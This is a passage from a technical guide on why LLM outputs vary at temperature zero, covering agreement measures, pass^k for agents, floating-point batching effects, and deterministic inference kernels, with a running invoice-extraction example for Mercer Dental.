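The same request may return different text even when a developer pins the model version, names the host and sets the temperature to zero. Atil and colleagues measured how often this happens in the ten-run experiment mentioned earlier. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. They used eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. Four came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

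### Agreement of text and agreement of answers

Atil and colleagues call their measure of identical text TARr, the total agreement rate for raw text, and their measure of identical extracted answers TARa. Both are percentages of questions, and a question counts only if every run agrees. Suppose a test has two questions and three runs:

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `The answer is a)` | `a) is the answer` | `a)` |
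| 2 | `c)` | `The answer is c)` | `c) 14` |

Neither question has three identical responses, so TARr is 0%. A good extractor returns "a" for all three responses to one question and "c" for all three responses to the other, so TARa is 100%.

These are GPT-4o's results on four of the tasks, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Same text in all ten runs (TARr) | Same answer in all ten runs (TARa) |
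|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 188 of the 282 accounting questions, and on 13 of those the entire response was identical each time. On the other 94, a third of the test, the answer changed at least once.

Developers usually write a parser after looking at a few responses, so a change in wording can break it. A pattern that looks for a letter after "answer is" matches `The answer is a)` but not `a) is the answer`. The program can therefore pass its tests one day and fail them the next with the same code, prompt and model. An enforced schema prevents this because the letter always arrives in the same field, but it doesn't stop the answer itself from changing, as it did on 94 questions.

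TARa also depends on the extractor, and Atil and colleagues warn that theirs has many hard-coded parts. For GPT-3.5 on the task about band and film names, without examples in the prompt, they list 97.2% agreement for text (TARr) and 95.6% for answers (TARa). This can't be right, because identical texts should always give identical answers.

### Fifteen points or seventy

The study's abstract reports that accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between whole runs of the same test. It also reports a gap of up to about 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance, but no run scored that high or that low.

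Atil and colleagues calculate a best possible score, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and a worst possible score, which counts it as right only if all ten did. The gap between the two was largest for Mixtral on the 100 college mathematics questions. It answered 75 questions correctly at least once and three every time, a gap of 72 points. Its median run scored 31.5%. In their discussion, Atil and colleagues confusingly call the 72 points a maximum-minimum difference, the name they had given to the spread between whole runs.

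The range of scores across runs can be much smaller than the gap between the share of questions a model gets right at least once and the share it gets right every time. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, independently in every run, each run would score around 50%, and the scores of ten runs would typically span about 15 points. Over those ten runs, the model would on average get 99.9% of the questions right at least once and 0.1% right every time, a gap of nearly 100 points.

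The 15-point figure is the one to use for comparing models on a single run each, because a five-point lead on a short test could disappear on the next run. The 72-point figure matters to someone who depends on individual answers, because for 72 of the 100 questions, whether Mixtral was right depended on the run.

### The same small model on a local machine

Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, was among the least stable on college mathematics when an outside company hosted it. Its ten runs never produced identical text for any question, and all ten gave the same answer for only 22% of questions. Atil and colleagues then ran the model on their own graphics processors without the optimisations that hosts use to serve many customers quickly, and the results were deterministic.

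So neither the model nor the processor makes variation inevitable. Atil and colleagues suspected that the optimisations, such as processing several customers' requests together, caused it, but they could not inspect the hosted services to check. They also found that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more stable, and guessed that this was because no other customer was using their copy. Later work traced the numerical cause to the way servers group requests.

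Longer responses varied more, in both text and answers. Each additional token is another chance for two runs to diverge, and once they do, the rest of the text can differ too. Atil and colleagues suggest that companies could limit output tokens to make responses more stable. A cap alone works poorly because it cuts off long answers without making the model write shorter ones. Asking for a short answer or using a schema with few fields is safer.

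### Newer measurements

All five models are now old. Newer studies still find variation in answers, but less of it. Most of these studies used different settings from Atil and colleagues, so their figures do not form a trend.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent open-ended prompts, such as a request for gardening advice, 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. At temperature zero, the number of distinct responses divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, or five to seven different texts per prompt, and 0.09 for Llama, or two or three. If all responses to a prompt were identical, the ratio would be 0.03 to 0.05. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run of either model gave a new text.

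Nicholson treats the fraction as roughly the chance that a second call gives a new answer, which can be misleading. If 30 runs gave one text 24 times and six others once each, the fraction would be 0.23, but another call would most likely repeat the common text. Her Llama result also differs from the deterministic result Atil and colleagues got. This may be because she ran the model with vLLM, which is built for speed, although she processed one request at a time and fixed the seed.

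In coding, the variation can be harmless. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names, comments and code order.

Judgements vary too, though not by much. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran 200 tests, five times each, of whether models agree with their own earlier answers. On average, 92.3% of a test's five runs gave its most common result. The figure was 96.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 94.7% for GPT-5.2, each on fewer than 20 tests. If the result is a yes or a no, the lowest possible score is 60%, because at least three of the five runs must agree.

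In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3 Flash scored conversations repeatedly at a temperature of 1. Each model's agreement with itself across runs was between 0.886 and 0.969 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with human raters was much lower, at 0.56 to 0.75 on a similar scale for a single run.

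### Consistent and wrong

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, looked at this difference question by question. They ran 26 downloadable models ten times on multiple-choice tests and called an answer consistent if at least nine of the ten runs gave it. Their lowest temperature was 0.3, so every run used sampling. The table shows the results for two of the models on a general knowledge test.

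| Model | Temperature | Consistent answers | Consistent but wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 22% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 18% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 16% | 80.5% |

The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between runs at the lower temperature, even though a fifth of its answers were inconsistent. Over a large test, the questions it newly gets right roughly cancel the ones it newly gets wrong, so a developer who checks only the total score would not see any instability.

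Pinhanez and colleagues propose that a program could ask ten times and decline to answer when the runs disagree. That works moderately well for the small model at a temperature of 1, where 86% of the consistent answers were right, but it leaves half the questions unanswered. It is almost useless for the large model. At a temperature of 0.3, that model gave about 19 wrong answers per hundred questions, and 18 of them were consistent, so ten runs would flag hardly any. For Mercer Dental, a better model therefore makes repeated extraction a weaker check on the invoice total and comparison with the invoice itself more important.

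The study also shows how much consistency depends on the length of the response. Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% of Pinhanez and colleagues' questions at a temperature of 0.3, while the hosted copy that Atil and colleagues tested gave ten matching answers on only 7% of the college mathematics questions at temperature zero. The questions and hosting differed, but Pinhanez and colleagues also stopped the model after three tokens, just enough for the answer letter.

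### When the temperature setting does nothing

Software between the developer and the model can hide that a model no longer accepts a temperature setting. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 economics problems in four versions each, running each version five times "at temperature zero" through the routing service OpenRouter.

OpenAI's own API rejects a request that sets a temperature for a reasoning model, but OpenRouter dropped the setting and let the request through. Akimitsu confirmed this by requesting a temperature of 1.5 from GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter and receiving a normal answer. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. When Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero, the final answers matched, but the reasoning differed, and the number of reasoning tokens differed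 by about 13%.

OpenRouter treats recent Claude models the same way. It says that temperature and related settings "are no longer supported and will be ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Sonnet 5. Anthropic's own API returns an error, so developers learn at once that the setting is gone, but a program that goes through OpenRouter can keep requesting temperature zero for months while the model samples at its default.

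Akimitsu's stability score therefore combines results from models that were actually running at temperature zero with results from models that were sampling. The score starts at 1 and loses 0.2 each time the answer changes over the five runs. The averages were between 0.86 and 0.88, or about two changes for every three sets of five runs. In the pilot, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer on about one question in five.

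Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1% but barely changed the stability score, which went from 0.878 to 0.869. On average, then, the models answered about as consistently as before, even though more of their answers were wrong.

Even where temperature zero is available, it is not always the best setting for a test. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a researcher named Miller, who argues that lowering the temperature can make a test score noisier. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With many runs per question at a temperature of 1, each question's average score approaches that chance, and the averages have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer,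 so every question scores either 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4. On a 50-question test, the standard error of the score is about 4 points at temperature 1 and 7 at temperature zero. If the live program will sample, the test should sample too and run each question several times.

### Seeds and fingerprints

Sampling needs random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In the earlier example, the digit `1` had a probability of 73% and a quotation mark had 27%. If the software draws 0.60, it picks the digit, and if it draws 0.80, it picks the quotation mark. The same seed produces the same numbers in the same order, so identical probabilities lead to identical text. But if the probabilities shift slightly between runs, which the seed doesn't prevent, the software can pick a different option on a draw near the boundary, and the texts differ from that point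 on.

OpenAI added a seed setting to its API on 6 November 2023, along with a `system_fingerprint` field in each response that identifies the server and software configuration that produced it. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent" outputs. A changed fingerprint means that OpenAI has changed something on its side and the outputs may differ, but two requests with the same fingerprint can still get different results.

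OpenAI still does not guarantee deterministic sampling. Its current API reference, *Create chat completion*, promises only a "best effort" and marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages their use and may remove them. *Advanced usage*, a guide on the same site, still recommends using the two together and does not mention the deprecation. The developer who started the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could not find a seed setting in the newer Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new projects.

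Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, makes the same best-effort promise. It adds that, even with a seed, responses are generally less deterministic when the limit on output tokens is higher, which fits Atil and colleagues' finding about length.

A program that needs the same result for the same invoice should therefore save the first checked result and reuse it. Mercer Dental's software could store each record under a hash of the email's text (a short code calculated from it) and look for a saved record before calling the model. The same text would then always produce the same record, whatever the provider does. Reusing a record also repeats any mistakes in it, so the software should store a record only after it passes every check.

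### Measuring how far JSON records differ

TARr is too strict for JSON, since it counts two records with the same fields in a different order as different. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that ignores field order, called semantic tree edit distance (STED). It treats each JSON document as a tree, with objects and lists as branches and single values as leaves, and calculates how much insertion, deletion and change is needed to turn one tree into the other.

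STED pairs up the parts of the two documents in whichever way gives the smallest total difference, so order doesn't matter. It compares numbers exactly, and compares field names and text by meaning, using a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The result is a similarity between 0 and 1. For two runs on the Harlow invoice, one with "Harlow Paper Ltd" and the other with "Harlow Paper", STED should give a similarity near 1, while an exact comparison would report a mismatch.

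Wang and colleagues tested STED on records they had altered. When they renamed every field to something equivalent, such as `userName` for `user_name`, the similarity was 0.86. When they moved fields into a new nested object, it was 0. Both changes would break a program that looks for `user_name` at the top level, so STED is too lenient about names to replace a validator. It is also lenient about content, since changes to the meaning of values lowered the average similarity only to 0.954, compared with 0.981 for harmless rewording.

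They then ran six models on 75 prompts, ten times at each of nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and gave each model a consistency score for structure and another for content.

| Model | Structure | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.999 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 0.946 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.829 | 0.289 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.770 | 0.423 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.734 | 0.336 |
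| Nova Pro | 0.728 | 0.340 |

A content score of 0.495 looks as though half the content changed, but the formula doesn't measure that. If $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities between runs, divided by the largest value it could have, the score is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

The power of 20 magnifies small differences, so a $\hat\sigma$ of only 0.018 lowers the score to about 0.49. The formula also uses the spread of the similarities, not their level, so if every pair of runs had a similarity of only 0.3, the score would be a perfect 1. The ranking of the models is probably informative, since one would expect sampling to vary the content and leave the structure stable. But the scores themselves have no clear meaning, and none of the measurements was taken at temperature zero.

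For a short record like the invoice, counting field by field is more informative. The software could run each of the 50 checked invoices ten times and report, for `supplier`, `date` and `total` separately, how many invoices had the same value in all ten runs and how many had the right one. Ten matching runs are limited evidence that the value for any one invoice is stable, because a value that changes in a quarter of all runs would still match in all ten about 6% of the time.

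### Success every time or at least once

Variation does more harm in agents, because a single task can involve dozens of model calls. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows written policies and uses tools to look up or change records. The software then compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent can reach the right result by any route.

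Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ each time, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all eight attempts succeed (pass^8) is about 17%, and the chance that at least one does (pass@8) is 99.9997%. Pass@k is the right measure for a retry loop, or for someone who generates eight programs and keeps one that passes the tests. A shop where eight customers ask for the same kind of refund needs pass^k, because each customer gets only one attempt and the shop wants all eight to go well.

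In practice, researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Eight runs form 28 pairs. If six of the runs succeed, both runs succeed in 15 of the pairs, so pass^2 is 54%. At least one succeeds in 27 of the pairs, so pass@2 is 96%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Recent work on training agents, such as *CAST* (2026), still reports pass^k.

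GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that averages 80% has a pass^8 of 17% if it succeeds 80% of the time on every task, but a pass^8 of 80% if it always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest. The first agent needs to be more consistent, while the second needs to learn the tasks it fails. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them.

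### Fifty steps in a row

If a task needs every step of a pipeline to succeed and the steps fail independently, the pipeline's reliability is likewise the product of the steps' reliabilities.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

For an agent to finish 99% of its 50-step tasks, each step has to succeed about 99.98% of the time, so a step that works 99% of the time is not dependable enough. Atil and colleagues make the same calculation for a chatbot that uses four classifiers in turn to decide where a conversation goes next. If each classifier is 95% stable, the whole chain takes the expected path only 81% of the time, and less often once stable but wrong answers are counted.

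Real steps are not independent. An unusual invoice may cause trouble at several steps, which concentrates failures in fewer tasks. An early mistake can also cause later ones, for example when the wrong supplier leads to the wrong payment terms. Agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which the multiplication does not account for. The table is a starting estimate, and a developer should replace it with the measured success rate of the whole pipeline.

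Checking the output after each step makes a long task much more likely to succeed. If a validator catches 90% of the failures at a step that fails 1% of the time, and a retry corrects the ones it catches, the step then fails 0.1% of the time. The chance of completing 50 such steps rises from 61% to 95%. If the validator runs only at the end, it can still detect a failure, but the program has to repeat the whole task.

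Measurements of agents' consistency are still less developed than those for single answers. In Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2, even repeated runs on the company's own service often differed in which requests led to a tool call, which gives some idea of how often an agent's first move changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency on τ-bench because the benchmark's long conversations give errors time to accumulate. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical tests that compare an agent's sequence of steps as well as its final output when users word the same request differently.

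The sequence of steps matters when some of them have effects outside the database. Two runs of Mercer Dental's agent might leave the same record in the ledger even though one emailed the supplier twice to ask for a missing date. If the developer compared only the final records, both runs would count as successes. The developer should therefore log every tool call and compare the calls that change something or contact someone.

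## Why identical requests diverge: the Thinking Machines experiment

Atil and colleagues measured how much hosted models vary at temperature zero, but they could not inspect the servers to find out why. In September 2025 the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered an explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, based on a model it ran itself.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model from Alibaba, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per response. The responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

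The split over the birthplace explains little of the variety, because the eight responses on one side of it can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts. The other 992 must have diverged into at least 72 versions later.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because there is no room for the end of 1,253.4. The loss is greatest when the numbers differ greatly in size:

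```python
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20   # gives 0.0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)   # gives 0.1
```

`1e20` is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the sum has too few digits to hold the 0.1, so subtracting `1e20` gives 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models are especially exposed to this because they usually run on 16-bit numbers. In BF16, the most common format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it rounds to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. With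 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total.

### How other people's requests change the order

A model calculates its logits from many long sums. Small programs called kernels divide these sums among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) in the way that keeps the cores busy. The best division depends on how many requests the GPU is processing at once.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with two cores and rows of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If there is only one row, each core takes half of it. If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. Suppose that the row is 900, 100, 4 and 4, and that the computer keeps three digits:

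| Rows in the batch | Order of addition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) | 1,000 + 8 | 1,010 |
| 4 | ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* | 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding 4 gives 1,000 again | 1,000 |

The exact total is 1,008, so neither result is right, and the row's own numbers never changed.

Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, because processing one at a time would leave most of a GPU idle. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Other people's requests affect a customer's calculation only by changing how the kernels divide the work; their text is not part of it.

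Thinking Machines Lab used a single matrix multiplication to show that batch size can change the output. It computed one row of the result alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each entry in the row is a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, and the two versions differed by up to 1,669. Running the script again gives the same difference, so each calculation is repeatable. A customer still sees varying responses because the server processes their request in a batch with other people's requests, which the customer can't reproduce.

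A server can also split a single request in different ways. It may process a long prompt in chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that processing 100 prompt tokens and then generating 50 groups the additions differently from processing all 150 as a prompt. This might explain why Nicholson got two or three different texts from a local model that handled one request at a time. The first run would have computed the whole prompt, and later runs may have reused part of it.

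These small differences can change final answers. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server running SGLang with its standard settings, the answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems changed.

### Near-ties

At temperature zero, a rounding difference matters only if it changes which token has the highest logit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, far too wide for rounding to matter. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001.

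Moving from one type of GPU to another in BF16 changed the gap by a median of 0.063. About 0.6% of positions have a smaller gap than that, and half of all changes favour the token that is already ahead, so roughly 0.3% of tokens would flip. A response of $L$ tokens then differs somewhere with probability $1-0.997^L$:

| Length of response | Chance of at least one flipped token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 6% |
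| 200 tokens | 45% |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% |

This is only a rough guide, and it probably overstates the risk for the Harlow record, because a model copying digits from an invoice seldom gives two digits nearly equal probability. The probabilities of "Harlow Paper" and "Harlow Paper Ltd" could be much closer. Changes in batching on a single type of GPU also altered fewer responses than changes of GPU did, at most about 25% in any of Cooper and colleagues' tests, compared with between 31% and 100%.

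Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens can differ too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server with a varying batch. The two versions of a response typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

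Rounding also affects models that sample. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated prompts 50 times alongside varying batches of other questions, and compared the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax function explains this. When two tokens compete, a small change $d$ in the gap between their logits moves a probability $p$ by about

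$$p(1-p)\,d$$

A change of 0.06 in log-odds, which a fixed seed cannot prevent, moves a probability of 50% by 1.5 percentage points but one of 99% by only 0.06 points.

### What the thread-timing explanation gets right

Before this experiment, engineers usually blamed the differences on the timing of threads, the streams of work that a GPU runs in parallel. They reasoned that threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage as an example of the common view.

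The account is right that floating-point rounding makes the order of addition matter, and that in some operations this order depends on which core finishes first. This happens when, for example, 100 cores each add one number to the same running total. Thinking Machines Lab calls this an atomic add, and says that one attention operation used in training may need it.

But the calculation that turns a prompt into logits normally contains no atomic adds. Kernels either keep each sum on one core or combine the partial sums in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time, which would be very unlikely if thread timing set the order of the additions. The company expects the outputs of servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs to vary with load too, since they also process requests in batches.

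Thread timing may still contribute to the variation in some software. Cooper and colleagues describe a classic way of splitting a matrix multiplication that adds partial sums in the order they arrive, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that not every implementation is repeatable. Varying batches are the better explanation for most hosted models, because they produce variation even where every kernel is repeatable.

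### Fixing the order

To remedy the divergence, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that each request's numbers go through the same additions in the same order, whatever the batch size. The company calls such kernels batch-invariant. Only three kinds of operation in the model needed new kernels, because the rest do not add up long lists of numbers.

**Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the average of their squares. The new kernel always processes each token's list on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

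Matrix multiplication libraries usually include several kernels for different batch sizes, some of which split each sum among cores. Thinking Machines compiled a single kernel and used it for every size. It reports that this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues later measured a 63% loss in peak speed with the same kernels, which they attribute to the kernels not using newer hardware features.

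Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest to fix. The software caches results for earlier tokens, and vLLM's kernel added up the cached and new entries separately. Suppose it works in blocks of 32. Then 80 cached entries and 48 new ones need three blocks and two blocks, five in all, while 128 new entries need four. The fix is to put the new entries into the cache before the kernel starts, so that the blocks always fall in the same places.

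One core would take too long to go through the whole cache for a long text, so kernels split the work among several. They usually work out how many cores they need and divide the cache equally, for example 1,000 entries into four parts of 250. A busier GPU might use two parts of 500, which changes the order of addition. The new kernel fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 entries always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

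With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The kernels would also have removed any effect of thread timing, so the repeated multiplication is better evidence that timing didn't cause the responses to differ.

The company measured how much determinism slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by generating 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, about 2.1 times as long, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long.

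### Twelve hardware configurations and 32-bit arithmetic

Batch size is one of the things that can change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across them, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

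| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise this as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", a figure that later papers often repeat. The 9% is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was probably much larger. It is also the most extreme case, from a test with 30 problems, where 9 points is fewer than three problems. The same model varied by only about one point on MATH500.

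The two DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, varied most on AIME'24. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced differing texts for over 90% of problems with 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) and for 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues report that full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full 32-bit storage.

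More precision makes flips rarer, but Cooper and colleagues found no level of precision at which flips stop. They found that the share of positions at risk shrinks in proportion to the rounding error, so a tenth of the error means about a tenth as many flips.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with large ones. Since neither small nor large batches are reliably steadier, a developer who runs a model locally should fix the batch size.

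### Cheaper ways to get identical responses

Since the experiment, several groups have reduced the cost of determinism or extended it to more kinds of hardware.

SGLang added a deterministic mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the mode uses the Thinking Machines kernels and cuts long prompts only at fixed points. The mode also computes random numbers from each request's own seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same text even above temperature zero, whatever else is in the batch. In one test with 50 trials, normal mode gave up to 18 different responses to the same prompt, and deterministic mode gave one. At launch the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-235B, which send each token through only part of the network.

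Serving software also splits each matrix of a large model over several GPUs, which then add their partial sums. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, show that changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition even when every kernel is batch-invariant. They ran Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. On average, the 12 configurations gave 12 different responses to an AIME'24 problem with standard kernels and 7.9 with batch-invariant ones.

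Their solution is to add the parts in a fixed tree. With eight parts, the software always computes

$$((1+2)+(3+4))+((5+6)+(7+8))$$

One GPU can add all eight parts, two can add four each, or four can add two each, and the additions are grouped the same way in every case. With this fixed grouping, all 12 configurations gave the same response.

Both approaches slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang, only one of which needed to be repeatable, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

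Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking the text afterwards. The server writes a stretch of tokens with the normal fast kernels, then recomputes it in a batch of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. If they differ at the fifth token, it keeps the first four, takes the fifth from the recomputed version and continues from there. Each request has a setting that turns the checking on. Even when every request needed checking, the server had to regenerate at most 11% of its tokens because of mismatches. The evaluation used only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

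CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt by itself, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy requests while it generates text. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size, so CoRun can keep using them.

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once the software has chosen them, but the choice itself depends on the batch. Detent finds the few values that determine the choice and fixes them before the server starts. A server can take up to 4.17 times as long if its traffic differs from the kind these values were tuned for.

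All of these methods can fail on a different GPU, because each generation has its own units for multiplying matrices, which round differently in undocumented ways. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, avoids those units and uses plain 32-bit operations that follow a published standard. Its results for the model's main matrix multiplications were identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the generated text differed between GPUs for only one GSM8K problem, and the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

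| Work | What can change without changing the response | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Batch size | 34% more time on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch size, number of GPUs | 22% to 63% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | Batch size | About 2% less output when one request in 11 needs determinism |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch size | 32.6 ms per generation step, compared with 19.4 ms normally and 88.4 ms with batch-invariant kernels |
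| Xin and colleagues | Batch size | 4% to 17% more time per output token |
| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type, for the main matrix multiplications | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Each group used its own models and hardware, so the slowdowns can't be ranked against each other. Even results for the same software vary widely. LMSYS reported a 34% slowdown for SGLang's deterministic mode with a small model on one GPU, while Xin and colleagues measured 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal time with larger models on four GPUs.

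A deterministic mode may also fail to give identical results on a particular model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed some comparisons in every category, and vLLM's logits never matched when the server split the prompt into different chunks. Many of these mismatches would be too small to change a token, but a developer who needs identical text should test the exact model and settings.

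Qin and colleagues wrote their own engine and proved mathematically that its scheduling and caching cannot affect the logits. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Hosted services in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not guarantee identical responses from their hosted models, even where they accept a seed or a temperature of zero.

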